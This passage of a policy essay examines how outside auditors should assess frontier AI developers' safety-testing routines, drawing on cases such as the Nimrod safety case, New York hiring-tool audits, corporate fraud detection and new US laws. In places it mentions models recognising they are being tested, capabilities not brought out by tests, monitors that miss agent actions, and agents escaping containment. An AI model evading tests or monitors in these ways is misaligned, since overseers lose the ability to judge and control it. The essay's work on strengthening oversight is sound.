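BAE Systems, the company that prepared the safety case, left about 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified". The hazard that probably destroyed the aircraft was among these. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was supposed to be the independent adviser but approved the work without reading BAE's reports. The Ministry of Defence team in charge of the aircraft also approved it.

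Haddon-Cave found that BAE had deliberately concealed from the ministry how much work was unfinished. But the reports listed the open hazards, so QinetiQ could have found the problem by reading them. The earlier idea of decoupling fits most of this case better than pretext does, because people completed the procedure without asking whether it had found the dangers.

This failure could easily recur in AI audits, which also rely on long technical documents. A developer that has released many models without a disaster may come to treat its safety argument as a formality, much as the Nimrod team did. An auditor can check for this with little effort by listing every risk in the argument and asking for the evidence that each was resolved. This check won't find hazards the developer failed to list.

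### New York's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City has required audits of a different kind of AI. Employers that use certain automated tools to screen applicants must hire an independent auditor every year and publish a summary of the results. The auditor works out how often the tool favours applicants of different sexes and races, but the law doesn't set a pass mark.

A few months after the law took effect, 155 students searched the websites and job listings of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found that 18 employers had posted an audit and 13 had posted the required notice to applicants. The law covers only tools that replace human judgement or strongly influence it, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do, so outsiders can't tell an employer that ignores the law from one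 that has no such tool. The researchers call this "null compliance". Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said that the law didn't apply to them.

The published results were suspiciously good. Auditors report an impact ratio, which is the rate at which a tool selects people from one group divided by its highest rate for any group. American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a rough warning sign of discrimination. Only nine of the 386 published ratios were below 0.8. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024), said that many, and possibly most, of the tools on the market would fall below it. Several also said that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to publish it.

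In those cases, the auditors had done their job, but the employer could see the result before deciding whether to publish it. Wright and colleagues point out that publishing a bad ratio could help someone sue the company, so a lawyer might well advise against it. An AI developer that could withdraw from an assessment before publication could also choose to keep a bad result private.

The audits were often incomplete. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, analysed 116 of them and judged them inadequate as evaluations of bias. One problem was missing information about applicants. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 42 of 100 women, so that the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.84. If the tool also rejected 20 women who had left the question about sex blank, the true selection rate for women would be 35 percent and the ratio 0.70. An auditor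 who calculated correctly from the recorded answers would still report 0.84.

The city agency that enforces the law did little to fill these gaps. It reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem. The State Comptroller, New York's chief public auditor, examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). If all 17 were real, the agency caught no more than about 6 percent of them. Its staff hadn't used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. The agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

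Nobody had to deceive the agency, since both reviewers had the same published documents. Regulators that receive annual audits of frontier developers could review them just as superficially, particularly if they lack technical staff. Null compliance should be less of a problem, because there are only a few frontier developers and they are well known. But the judgements are harder, because auditors may have to decide whether a whole safety argument is sound, whereas hiring auditors apply a fixed formula to two or three characteristics.

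### How corporate fraud comes to light

Many proposals for AI audits take financial audits, which are much older, as a model, but external financial auditors reveal only a small share of the frauds that become public. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied who exposed alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Auditors exposed about one in ten, and employees about one in six. Journalists and industry regulators also exposed more than auditors did.

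The gap is wider in *Occupational Fraud 2024*, a report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases in its survey, and external audits uncovered 3 percent. Most of these cases involved staff who cheated their employer, so they are a poor match for a company that misleads outsiders. Employers also have more reason to encourage tips about theft than about their own deception.

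Both figures cover only frauds that someone discovered. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates the rest by studying companies that had to change auditors when Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, after the fraud at its client Enron. These companies faced much closer scrutiny, so their hidden frauds were more likely to surface. By comparing them with other companies, the paper estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. If auditors expose about a tenth of that third, they publicly expose roughly 3 percent of all frauds. This figure is rough because it combines two studies with different definitions.

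Financial audits have value beyond the fraud they detect. They may deter fraud, and an auditor who makes a client correct its accounts before publication prevents a scandal that will not appear in any study. Financial auditors also spend most of their time looking for errors, which are more common than fraud.

AI assessors may depend on tips more than financial auditors do, because AI developers have far fewer established record-keeping rules than companies have for their accounts. That makes it more serious if the October dismissals at OpenAI discourage people from giving tips.

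### Who chooses and pays the assessors

Frontier developers mostly choose their own outside assessors, as Gujarat's factories did under the old system. In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter that sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators should be independent and keep editorial control. A developer shouldn't own or govern them, give them other significant business, or make any payment depend on their findings.
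2. Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, access and terms, and be able to speak directly to the developer's board. Developers should be able to redact findings only for a limited time and on narrow grounds.
4. Evaluators need protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that continues if their findings embarrass the developer.
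5. Their access should match that of senior employees who do similar work.

A ban on payments tied to findings wouldn't have fixed the old system in Gujarat. An auditor who knew that a high reading would lose next year's work had reason to report a low one, even without a contract that rewarded it. The fourth condition comes closer to solving this, because an assessor with secure funding has less to lose. But the letter lets developers choose their assessors and doesn't require anyone to repeat the work. Several organisations working in one company could catch each other's mistakes if some of their tasks overlapped, but not if each studied a different risk.

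Some signatories lead or work for organisations that compete for this kind of work, including Transluce, METR and SecureBio, and that would benefit from rules excluding large consultancies. This is a reason to examine the conditions carefully, but the evidence from Gujarat and Grenfell supports the concern about money regardless of who raises it.

Anthropic has named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a December 2025 partnership. Each expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. The arrangement appears to conflict with the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other significant business.

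An assessor's other business with a developer can matter more than the audit fee. Suppose an assessor earns $2 million a year from auditing a developer and $50 million from selling services with it (these figures are invented and are not estimates of Accenture's). If a harsh report ended the whole relationship, the assessor would lose $52 million a year rather than just the $2 million audit fee. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives Enron as a warning, because Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the company while auditing its accounts.

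None of this shows that Accenture will be lenient with Anthropic. A public failure could damage the firm's reputation with its many other clients. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can be a stronger incentive in markets with a few big auditors, but they add that American experience suggests it isn't enough without regulatory oversight. Readers of Accenture's reports could better judge the risk of leniency if the companies published the value of their joint business and said whether the people who run it have any influence over the evaluators.

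METR takes no payment for at least some of its work, including its evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it had no income from that job to protect. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text. METR still needs a developer's permission to evaluate its next model, so the developer could punish an unwelcome report by refusing access. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

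### The case for letting developers choose

Developers have some good reasons to pick their assessors. An embedded evaluator may see unreleased models and learn about exploitable security flaws. A developer would be reckless to admit someone chosen at random, who might have weak security or work for a competitor. Few people have the necessary skills, and even they need time to learn how the company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues recognise a similar problem in financial auditing, where learning a client's books is expensive, and suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year.

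A developer can also argue that it ought to pay its assessor because its models create the risk and it has the money. Koivula and Tlaie call charitable funding for assessors unpredictable and insufficient. Charities may also have strong views about AI, so an assessor that depends on them can face pressure too. Duflo and colleagues knew of no audit market in which the audited company doesn't hire the auditor directly. A developer can cite this to show that the arrangement is normal, but Duflo and colleagues took it as evidence that the conflict of interest is everywhere, so it hardly supports the arrangement.

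Security concerns justify giving a developer a say over who may enter the building, but not a free choice of auditor. The developer could approve a list of qualified organisations in advance, and someone else could then choose from it. The developer could still object to a choice if it gave a specific reason. Assignments of two or three years would give auditors time to learn the systems. This arrangement would preserve much of what random assignment achieved in Gujarat, provided the list included organisations with a record of reporting unwelcome findings.

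Developers can also pay for audits without choosing the auditors. Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers contribute to a common fund, which would select and pay the assessors. They suggest 0.05 percent of each company's capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million for the top companies. Even $10 million would probably cover a year's audit at the third of the four assurance levels. They also want assessors to rotate after a set period so that no assessor grows dependent on one company.

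The fund's weak point is who controls it. Koivula and Tlaie propose that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, help start the fund and that an independent nonprofit run it. If developers could influence appointments to that nonprofit, they would regain some of the control that the fund was meant to remove. There may also be too few qualified assessors at first for random selection to mean much. Repeat checks would need only two capable organisations, because the fund could pay one to redo part of the other's assessment. The second team might be wrong, but if the two disagreed, the fund would know where to look.

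## When a documented routine is adequate assurance

Even an auditor whom the developer neither chose nor pays must eventually stop checking and decide whether to accept the testing routine. No audit can rule out every kind of cover, so the auditor needs a rule for how much evidence is enough. The four main options are to accept a routine that meets a standard, to judge it only by its results, to presume good faith until something suggests otherwise, and to assume deception from the start.

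### Accepting a routine that meets a standard

The simplest rule is to accept any routine that conforms to a published standard. The hypothetical developer would pass if its biology tests, threshold and sign-offs had every feature the standard lists. Experts can write that list before they know which company will fail it, every developer must meet the same requirements, and two competent auditors should reach the same answer. The rule also limits the auditor's discretion, much as a written procedure limits a police officer conducting an inventory search.

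California's legislators considered giving such conformity legal force. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let private bodies, approved by the state's attorney general, certify AI models. According to the bill summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer took reasonable care if its model was certified when someone was hurt, though the injured person could have tried to prove otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this protection a "certification shield". The same source's summary of the version that became law in September 2026 contains no such presumption.

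The main objection, from Krawiec, is that companies can easily copy the outward signs of a good programme. A standard can also leave out what matters most. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists assumptions that must hold before a low test score shows that a model is safe. The testers must have thought of every way the model could cause the harm in question, and they must have brought out its full ability. No model should be able to do the dangerous task while failing the test task. A routine could have every feature on a checklist even if one of these assumptions is false.

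Barnett and Thiergart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want regulators to make developers publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. They want development to stop if the justifications are inadequate, which is a strict demand because they think nobody can yet justify many of the assumptions.

### Judging only by results

An auditor could instead ignore the paperwork and look at results. If the auditor gives a model new biology problems and finds that it can do what the developer's tests had seemed to rule out, the routine has failed, even if the developer meant well. As argued earlier, a test prevents harm only through what it detects and what the developer does next. Evaluators who test a model without examining the company work roughly this way.

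The rule works badly if "results" means accidents avoided, because catastrophes are rare. If a good routine leaves a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe each year and a bad one leaves 5 percent, a developer with the good routine has a 95 percent chance of getting through five years without a catastrophe, and a developer with the bad one has a 77 percent chance. The likelihood ratio of bad to good is about 0.8, so five years without a catastrophe should hardly change an auditor's mind, and waiting for an accident would settle the question too late.

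Test results arrive sooner, but they depend on how well the testers elicited the model's behaviour, and the model may have recognised that it was being tested. They also cover only the current model, while the auditor may want to rely on the routine next year.

### Presuming good faith

An auditor could approve a developer's documented routine unless there are specific signs of bad faith, which is how the U.S. Supreme Court treated the police in Steven Bertine's case. Such signs might include a threshold changed after a model was scored, a shorter test for the most valuable model, or a test dropped without a written reason.

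This rule has a good deal in its favour. If most managers mean well, as Krawiec thinks, a presumption of bad faith would usually be wrong. Innocence is also very hard to prove from records. Testers may be more candid with an auditor who doesn't treat them as suspects, and their candour is one of the few ways to learn about a test that left no record.

But the developer controls most of the places where signs that a routine is being used as cover would appear. An auditor without a subpoena may never see a note that would overturn the presumption that the documented routine is adequate. A developer could then keep that presumption by refusing access. The rule is defensible only if a developer loses the presumption when it withholds records or interviews without a specific reason.

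### Assuming deception

The most demanding rule is to treat the developer as a possible liar and accept only evidence that a liar couldn't have arranged. An auditor following this rule would have wanted road measurements from Volkswagen before believing the laboratory figures. The auditor doesn't have to judge anyone's character, and an honest developer can pass the same checks. When a mistaken approval could kill many people, a few million dollars for those checks may look cheap.

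Brundage and colleagues reserve this approach for the highest stakes and think auditors can't yet carry it out in full. It can also focus auditors on the wrong problem, since an auditor who spends the budget searching for secret training runs may not notice that the testers gave the model no tools. And while audits remain voluntary, developers can choose not to invite auditors who might accuse them.

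Under American auditing standards, financial auditors assume neither that managers are dishonest nor that their honesty is beyond question. That seems the right starting point for AI auditors too. They can then use a standard to help decide what to ask for, check the answers with independent tests, and adjust their level of suspicion to the evidence and the stakes.

### What an audit opinion can assert

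Auditing standards distinguish between reasonable and limited assurance. For reasonable assurance, auditors gather enough evidence to state with high confidence, but not certainty, that a claim is correct in all material respects. For limited assurance, they do considerably less work, often mostly interviews and comparisons of figures, and report only that nothing came to their attention to suggest the claim was wrong. A hurried reader could easily confuse the two statements.

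The difference is partly one of sample size. Suppose the invented developer's procedure calls for a second person to check the harness settings before each test run. Staff made 200 runs last year and skipped the check on 10 of them. An auditor who examines 25 runs at random has about a 75 percent chance of finding at least one skipped check. With 60 runs, the chance rises to about 97 percent. Both auditors might truthfully report that they found no exceptions, but the second report would deserve much more weight. (Auditing standards don't define the two kinds of assurance by percentages like these.)

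Auditors also assess a control's design separately from its operation. A control is a step meant to prevent or catch a mistake, such as having a second person check the work. An opinion on design applies to a single date and means that the control would do its job if people carried it out as written. An opinion on operation covers a period, often six months or a year, and means that people did carry it out.

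This distinction works well for the harness check, which staff repeat hundreds of times, but less well for the rule that managers must hold back a model above the threshold. If no model crossed the threshold last year, managers never had to hold one back. The auditor can report that someone compared every score with the threshold, but has no evidence that a high score would have delayed a release. A drill could provide a little evidence. The developer would give its release managers an invented high score without telling them it was invented, and the auditor would watch what they did for the next few hours. Managers who guessed that it was a drill could hold the model knowing that they weren't delaying a real release, so the drill would be better evidence that they receive the warning than that they would act on it.

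### Conformity, effectiveness and purpose

Opinions on the same routine can also concern different properties of it. In the table, each opinion on the biology battery could be true even if the one below it is false.

| Opinion | What the auditor would assert | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Conformity | The developer ran the battery, applied the threshold and obtained the approvals that its policy requires | Policy, test logs, release records |
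| Effectiveness | The battery would probably detect a dangerous model, and managers would then act | Independent tests, detection and false-alarm rates, responses to earlier failures |
| Purpose | The choices that managers made about the battery fit the aim of finding dangerous models | Dates, rejected alternatives, messages, interviews, comparisons between models |

In *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, Homewood and colleagues (2025) develop the conformity opinion for AI, in which an outsider assesses whether a developer is complying with its own safety framework, the published policy that sets out its tests, thresholds and safeguards. They expect reviews to improve compliance and to reassure people inside and outside the company. The drawbacks they identify include expense, risks to confidential information, and damage to a developer's reputation. They also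 ask how a review's findings could guide later decisions about development and deployment. This matters because a review, like a test, is weaker if its findings can't change any decision.

A conformity opinion would catch a developer that promised 150 attempts and made 10. But it would not reveal faults in the framework itself, such as a promise of only 10 attempts. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to set their own criteria where necessary, and to judge a company against regulations and good industry practice as well as its own policy.

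Opinions about why managers chose their tests have a different limit, because no set of records can prove that managers aimed only to find danger. An auditor can reasonably write, "In the twelve release decisions we examined, we found no sign that managers chose tests for their low scores." The form of that opinion is close to limited assurance, however much work the auditor did. No auditor could gather enough evidence to certify that a developer "takes safety seriously."

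### What current rules call for

Five current rules and commitments bear on audits of frontier developers. None asks directly for an opinion on purpose.

| Rule | Force | What the outsider has to assess |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory for large developers from 2028 | Conformity with the law and the developer's own framework; internal controls |
| California AB 1405 | Binds auditors from 2029 but doesn't itself make developers commission audits | Whether the developer carried out its internal safety protocols; gaps in the audit |
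| California SB 813 | Voluntary | AI risks, with methods and standards still to come |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Applies to developers that sign it | The model |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Whether controls operate "as intended" |

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that, among Illinois, California and New York, only Illinois required independent audits as of July 2026. The requirement applies to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that passes that threshold later has 90 days before the requirement takes effect, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

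The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires these developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how they set thresholds, respond to test results, and review those results before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The law doesn't set the thresholds. Each year, an auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and assess its internal controls in detail, including whether it has given the senior staff in charge real power. This goes somewhat beyond checking paperwork. The law refers auditors to generally accepted auditing standards for the strength of their opinion.

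Two provisions of the Illinois law involve motive. If a developer departs materially from the requirements, the auditor has to explain the departure "and its rationale". So if the framework promised 150 attempts and the testers made 10, the report would have to give a reason, which readers could compare with what the developer did for other models. The same part of the law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework, unless they were both reasonable and made in good faith. An auditor who finds a false statement may therefore have to consider whether the people who made it believed it, though sincerity alone would not excuse them.

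The developer chooses and pays the auditor, although neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the findings. Auditors get all "materials" reasonably necessary for their work, but may have to read them on site without taking copies. The audit provisions don't mention interviews. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, so it can't keep a bad result private the way employers in New York did. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, with monthly updates to those who report and quarterly summaries for directors. An auditor who obtained those summaries could see which concerns reached directors and compare them with later decisions.

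California's new laws mostly regulate the auditors. *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026) requires auditors to register with the state if they assess controls that an AI developer needs to comply with state law. They can't audit their own work, and their reports must describe whether the company "implemented and adhered to" its internal safety protocols within the audit's scope. Auditors must also disclose material gaps in their evidence or access, which is valuable because it lets readers tell whether an auditor found no problems or was unable to look for them. Accountants can meet the reporting and independence rules by following their profession's standards, which allow for both limited and reasonable assurance.

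SB 813, which has lost its legal shield, now directs the state to designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in AI risk. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, describes the framework as voluntary. The value of these organisations' approval will depend on standards that working groups have yet to help identify.

The EU Code calls for evidence about models more than about companies. It requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", as quoted in a footnote by Charnock and colleagues. Such an evaluation can show that a developer's own tests missed something, but it doesn't by itself require the evaluator to find out how managers used the score.

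President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord in September, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as voluntary. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces the commitment to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The company decides what is intended, so a monitor that flags one agent action in a thousand may be operating as intended. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord doesn't establish a common government-appointed auditor or specify a single testing method, so each company's auditor could interpret the phrase differently.

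### When to investigate further

None of these rules tells an auditor when to stop. A simple calculation can help. The auditor should investigate further if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *C*

where *p* is the chance that the routine is cover, *d* is the chance that deeper work would find this out, *L* is the loss that finding out would avoid, and *C* is the cost of the work.

After reviewing the complete file, the auditor of the invented developer had a 19 percent suspicion that the testing was cover. Assume that a deeper audit costs $1 million, about the price of the second assurance level, that it has a 50 percent chance of discovering cover if it exists, and that discovery avoids a $50 million loss. The expected benefit is 0.19 × 0.5 × $50 million, or $4.75 million, so the deeper audit is worth doing. If the records also showed a failed test that had led to a costly delay, the suspicion would be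 2.3 percent and the expected benefit only about $0.6 million, so the auditor should stop. With these figures, the expected benefit equals the cost of the deeper audit at a suspicion of 4 percent.

The second answer depends heavily on the assumed loss. The $50 million figure assumes that testing for show adds a 5 percent chance of a $1 billion accident. If the accident would cost $10 billion, the expected loss avoided is $500 million, and even a 2.3 percent chance that the testing is for show justifies spending up to $5.75 million on further work. The answer changes once the expected loss exceeds about $87 million. Illinois's definition of catastrophic risk starts at $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and nobody can estimate the probability of such an event precisely enough to be confident that the expected loss is below $87 million. So for models that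 might cause a catastrophe, good records alone will rarely justify stopping after a light audit.

The starting estimate also matters. An auditor who began at 50 percent suspicion would still be at about 9 percent after seeing the costly delay. If the loss would be $50 million, the deeper work would be worth more than $2 million to this auditor, who should therefore continue even though the first auditor would stop.

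If the deeper audit finds no cover, the suspicion falls from 19 percent to about 10 percent. A second search of the same quality would still be worth about $2.6 million, and a third about $1.4 million. After three clean searches, a fourth would be worth less than it costs. These figures assume that each search has a fresh 50 percent chance of finding any cover that exists, which requires looking somewhere new. Reading the same logs again would lower the suspicion very little.

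Some forms of cover are nearly impossible to find. If a review of messages had only a 5 percent chance of exposing the manager who keeps the computing budget small, it would be worth less than half a million dollars even at a suspicion of 19 percent. The auditor would do better to rerun the battery with a larger budget. If the score rose sharply, the developer could avoid the same loss by replacing the battery, whatever the manager's reason for keeping the budget small.

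The calculation so far also understates the benefit of a deeper audit because it ignores sincere routines that don't work, which the audit can find too. If there is also a 5 percent chance that the battery is honest but ineffective, and the same odds and losses apply, the benefit rises by $1.25 million. That is enough to justify the deeper audit even when the chance that the routine is cover is only 2.3 percent.

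Whether a deeper audit seems worthwhile also depends on who calculates its value. A developer that would bear only a fifth of the $50 million loss would value the deeper audit at $950,000 when the suspicion is 19 percent, and would decline to pay $1 million for it. For society as a whole, the same audit is worth almost five times its cost. This is a reason to let the auditor or a regulator, rather than the company that pays, decide how deep to go, within limits. Auditors who earn more by doing more work have the opposite bias, so someone else should review their estimates.

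### Conditions for accepting a routine

An auditor can reasonably accept a documented testing routine if it meets these conditions:

1. Before anyone saw the scores, the developer wrote down what the tests should detect, what assumptions they depend on, and what it would do about a bad result.
2. Outside experts have examined those assumptions and found them justified.
3. The auditor's own tests, with strong elicitation and questions new to the developer, support the developer's results.
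4. Staff followed the routine for every model in the period, including models for internal use only, and managers acted on the bad results. If there were none, the opinion says so.
5. The auditor received the records and interviews requested, or a specific reason for each refusal, and the opinion lists what was missing.
6. The remaining suspicion, of cover or of honest failure, is too small to justify more work.

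A developer can meet these conditions without pure motives. The managers who test only to keep a government contract could pass, and so could the sincere developer that has never had to delay a release. The sincere testers who forgot to give their model any tools would fail the third condition, and the manager with the small computing budget probably would too.

The second condition may be achievable for some dangers but not others. Barnett and Thiergart think experts might be able to justify the assumptions behind tests for misuse, where testers can give themselves more access to the model than any criminal would have. For harm that a model might cause on its own initiative, they see no way yet to show that testers have brought out its full ability or thought of every route it could take. An auditor might therefore accept the biology battery but not the same developer's tests for autonomous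 behaviour, a difference that a single certificate for the whole company would hide.

### Changes that void the acceptance

An auditor who accepts a documented routine should specify the model versions, safeguards and dates the acceptance covers, because AI systems change within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. They propose that auditors periodically reassess slow-moving matters such as governance and safety culture, and automatically monitor settings that change quickly.

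The acceptance should lapse when the system in use is no longer the one the auditor examined, for example because the developer has introduced a new model or given an old one a new tool. This implies no wrongdoing by the developer. The acceptance should also lapse when elicitation methods improve. If testers learn to get much higher scores from the same model, as the UK institute did when it raised the computing limit for simulated cyberattacks, an earlier low score no longer supports the claim. Leaked test questions have a similar effect, since the model may have learned the answers. The developer then needs a new assessment of the affected part, but the rest of the opinion can stand.

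Auditors should look more closely when the company changes how it makes decisions. If it raises a threshold, cuts the testers' time or budget, or lets a new executive waive the rules, the old evidence about how managers respond to bad results may no longer apply. Under the Illinois law, a large developer must publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. An auditor can compare the date and reasons with the scores that staff had seen by then. Charnock and colleagues also want serious incidents to prompt targeted investigations. If an agent escapes, an assumption about containment was wrong, though that doesn't prove the routine was a pretext.

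Evidence that someone misled the auditor is more serious, because it means the opinion was unsound from the day the auditor signed it. If someone hid a test run or coached a witness, the auditor should publicly withdraw the acceptance rather than let it expire. The auditor should also reopen any earlier approvals that relied on the same people's word.
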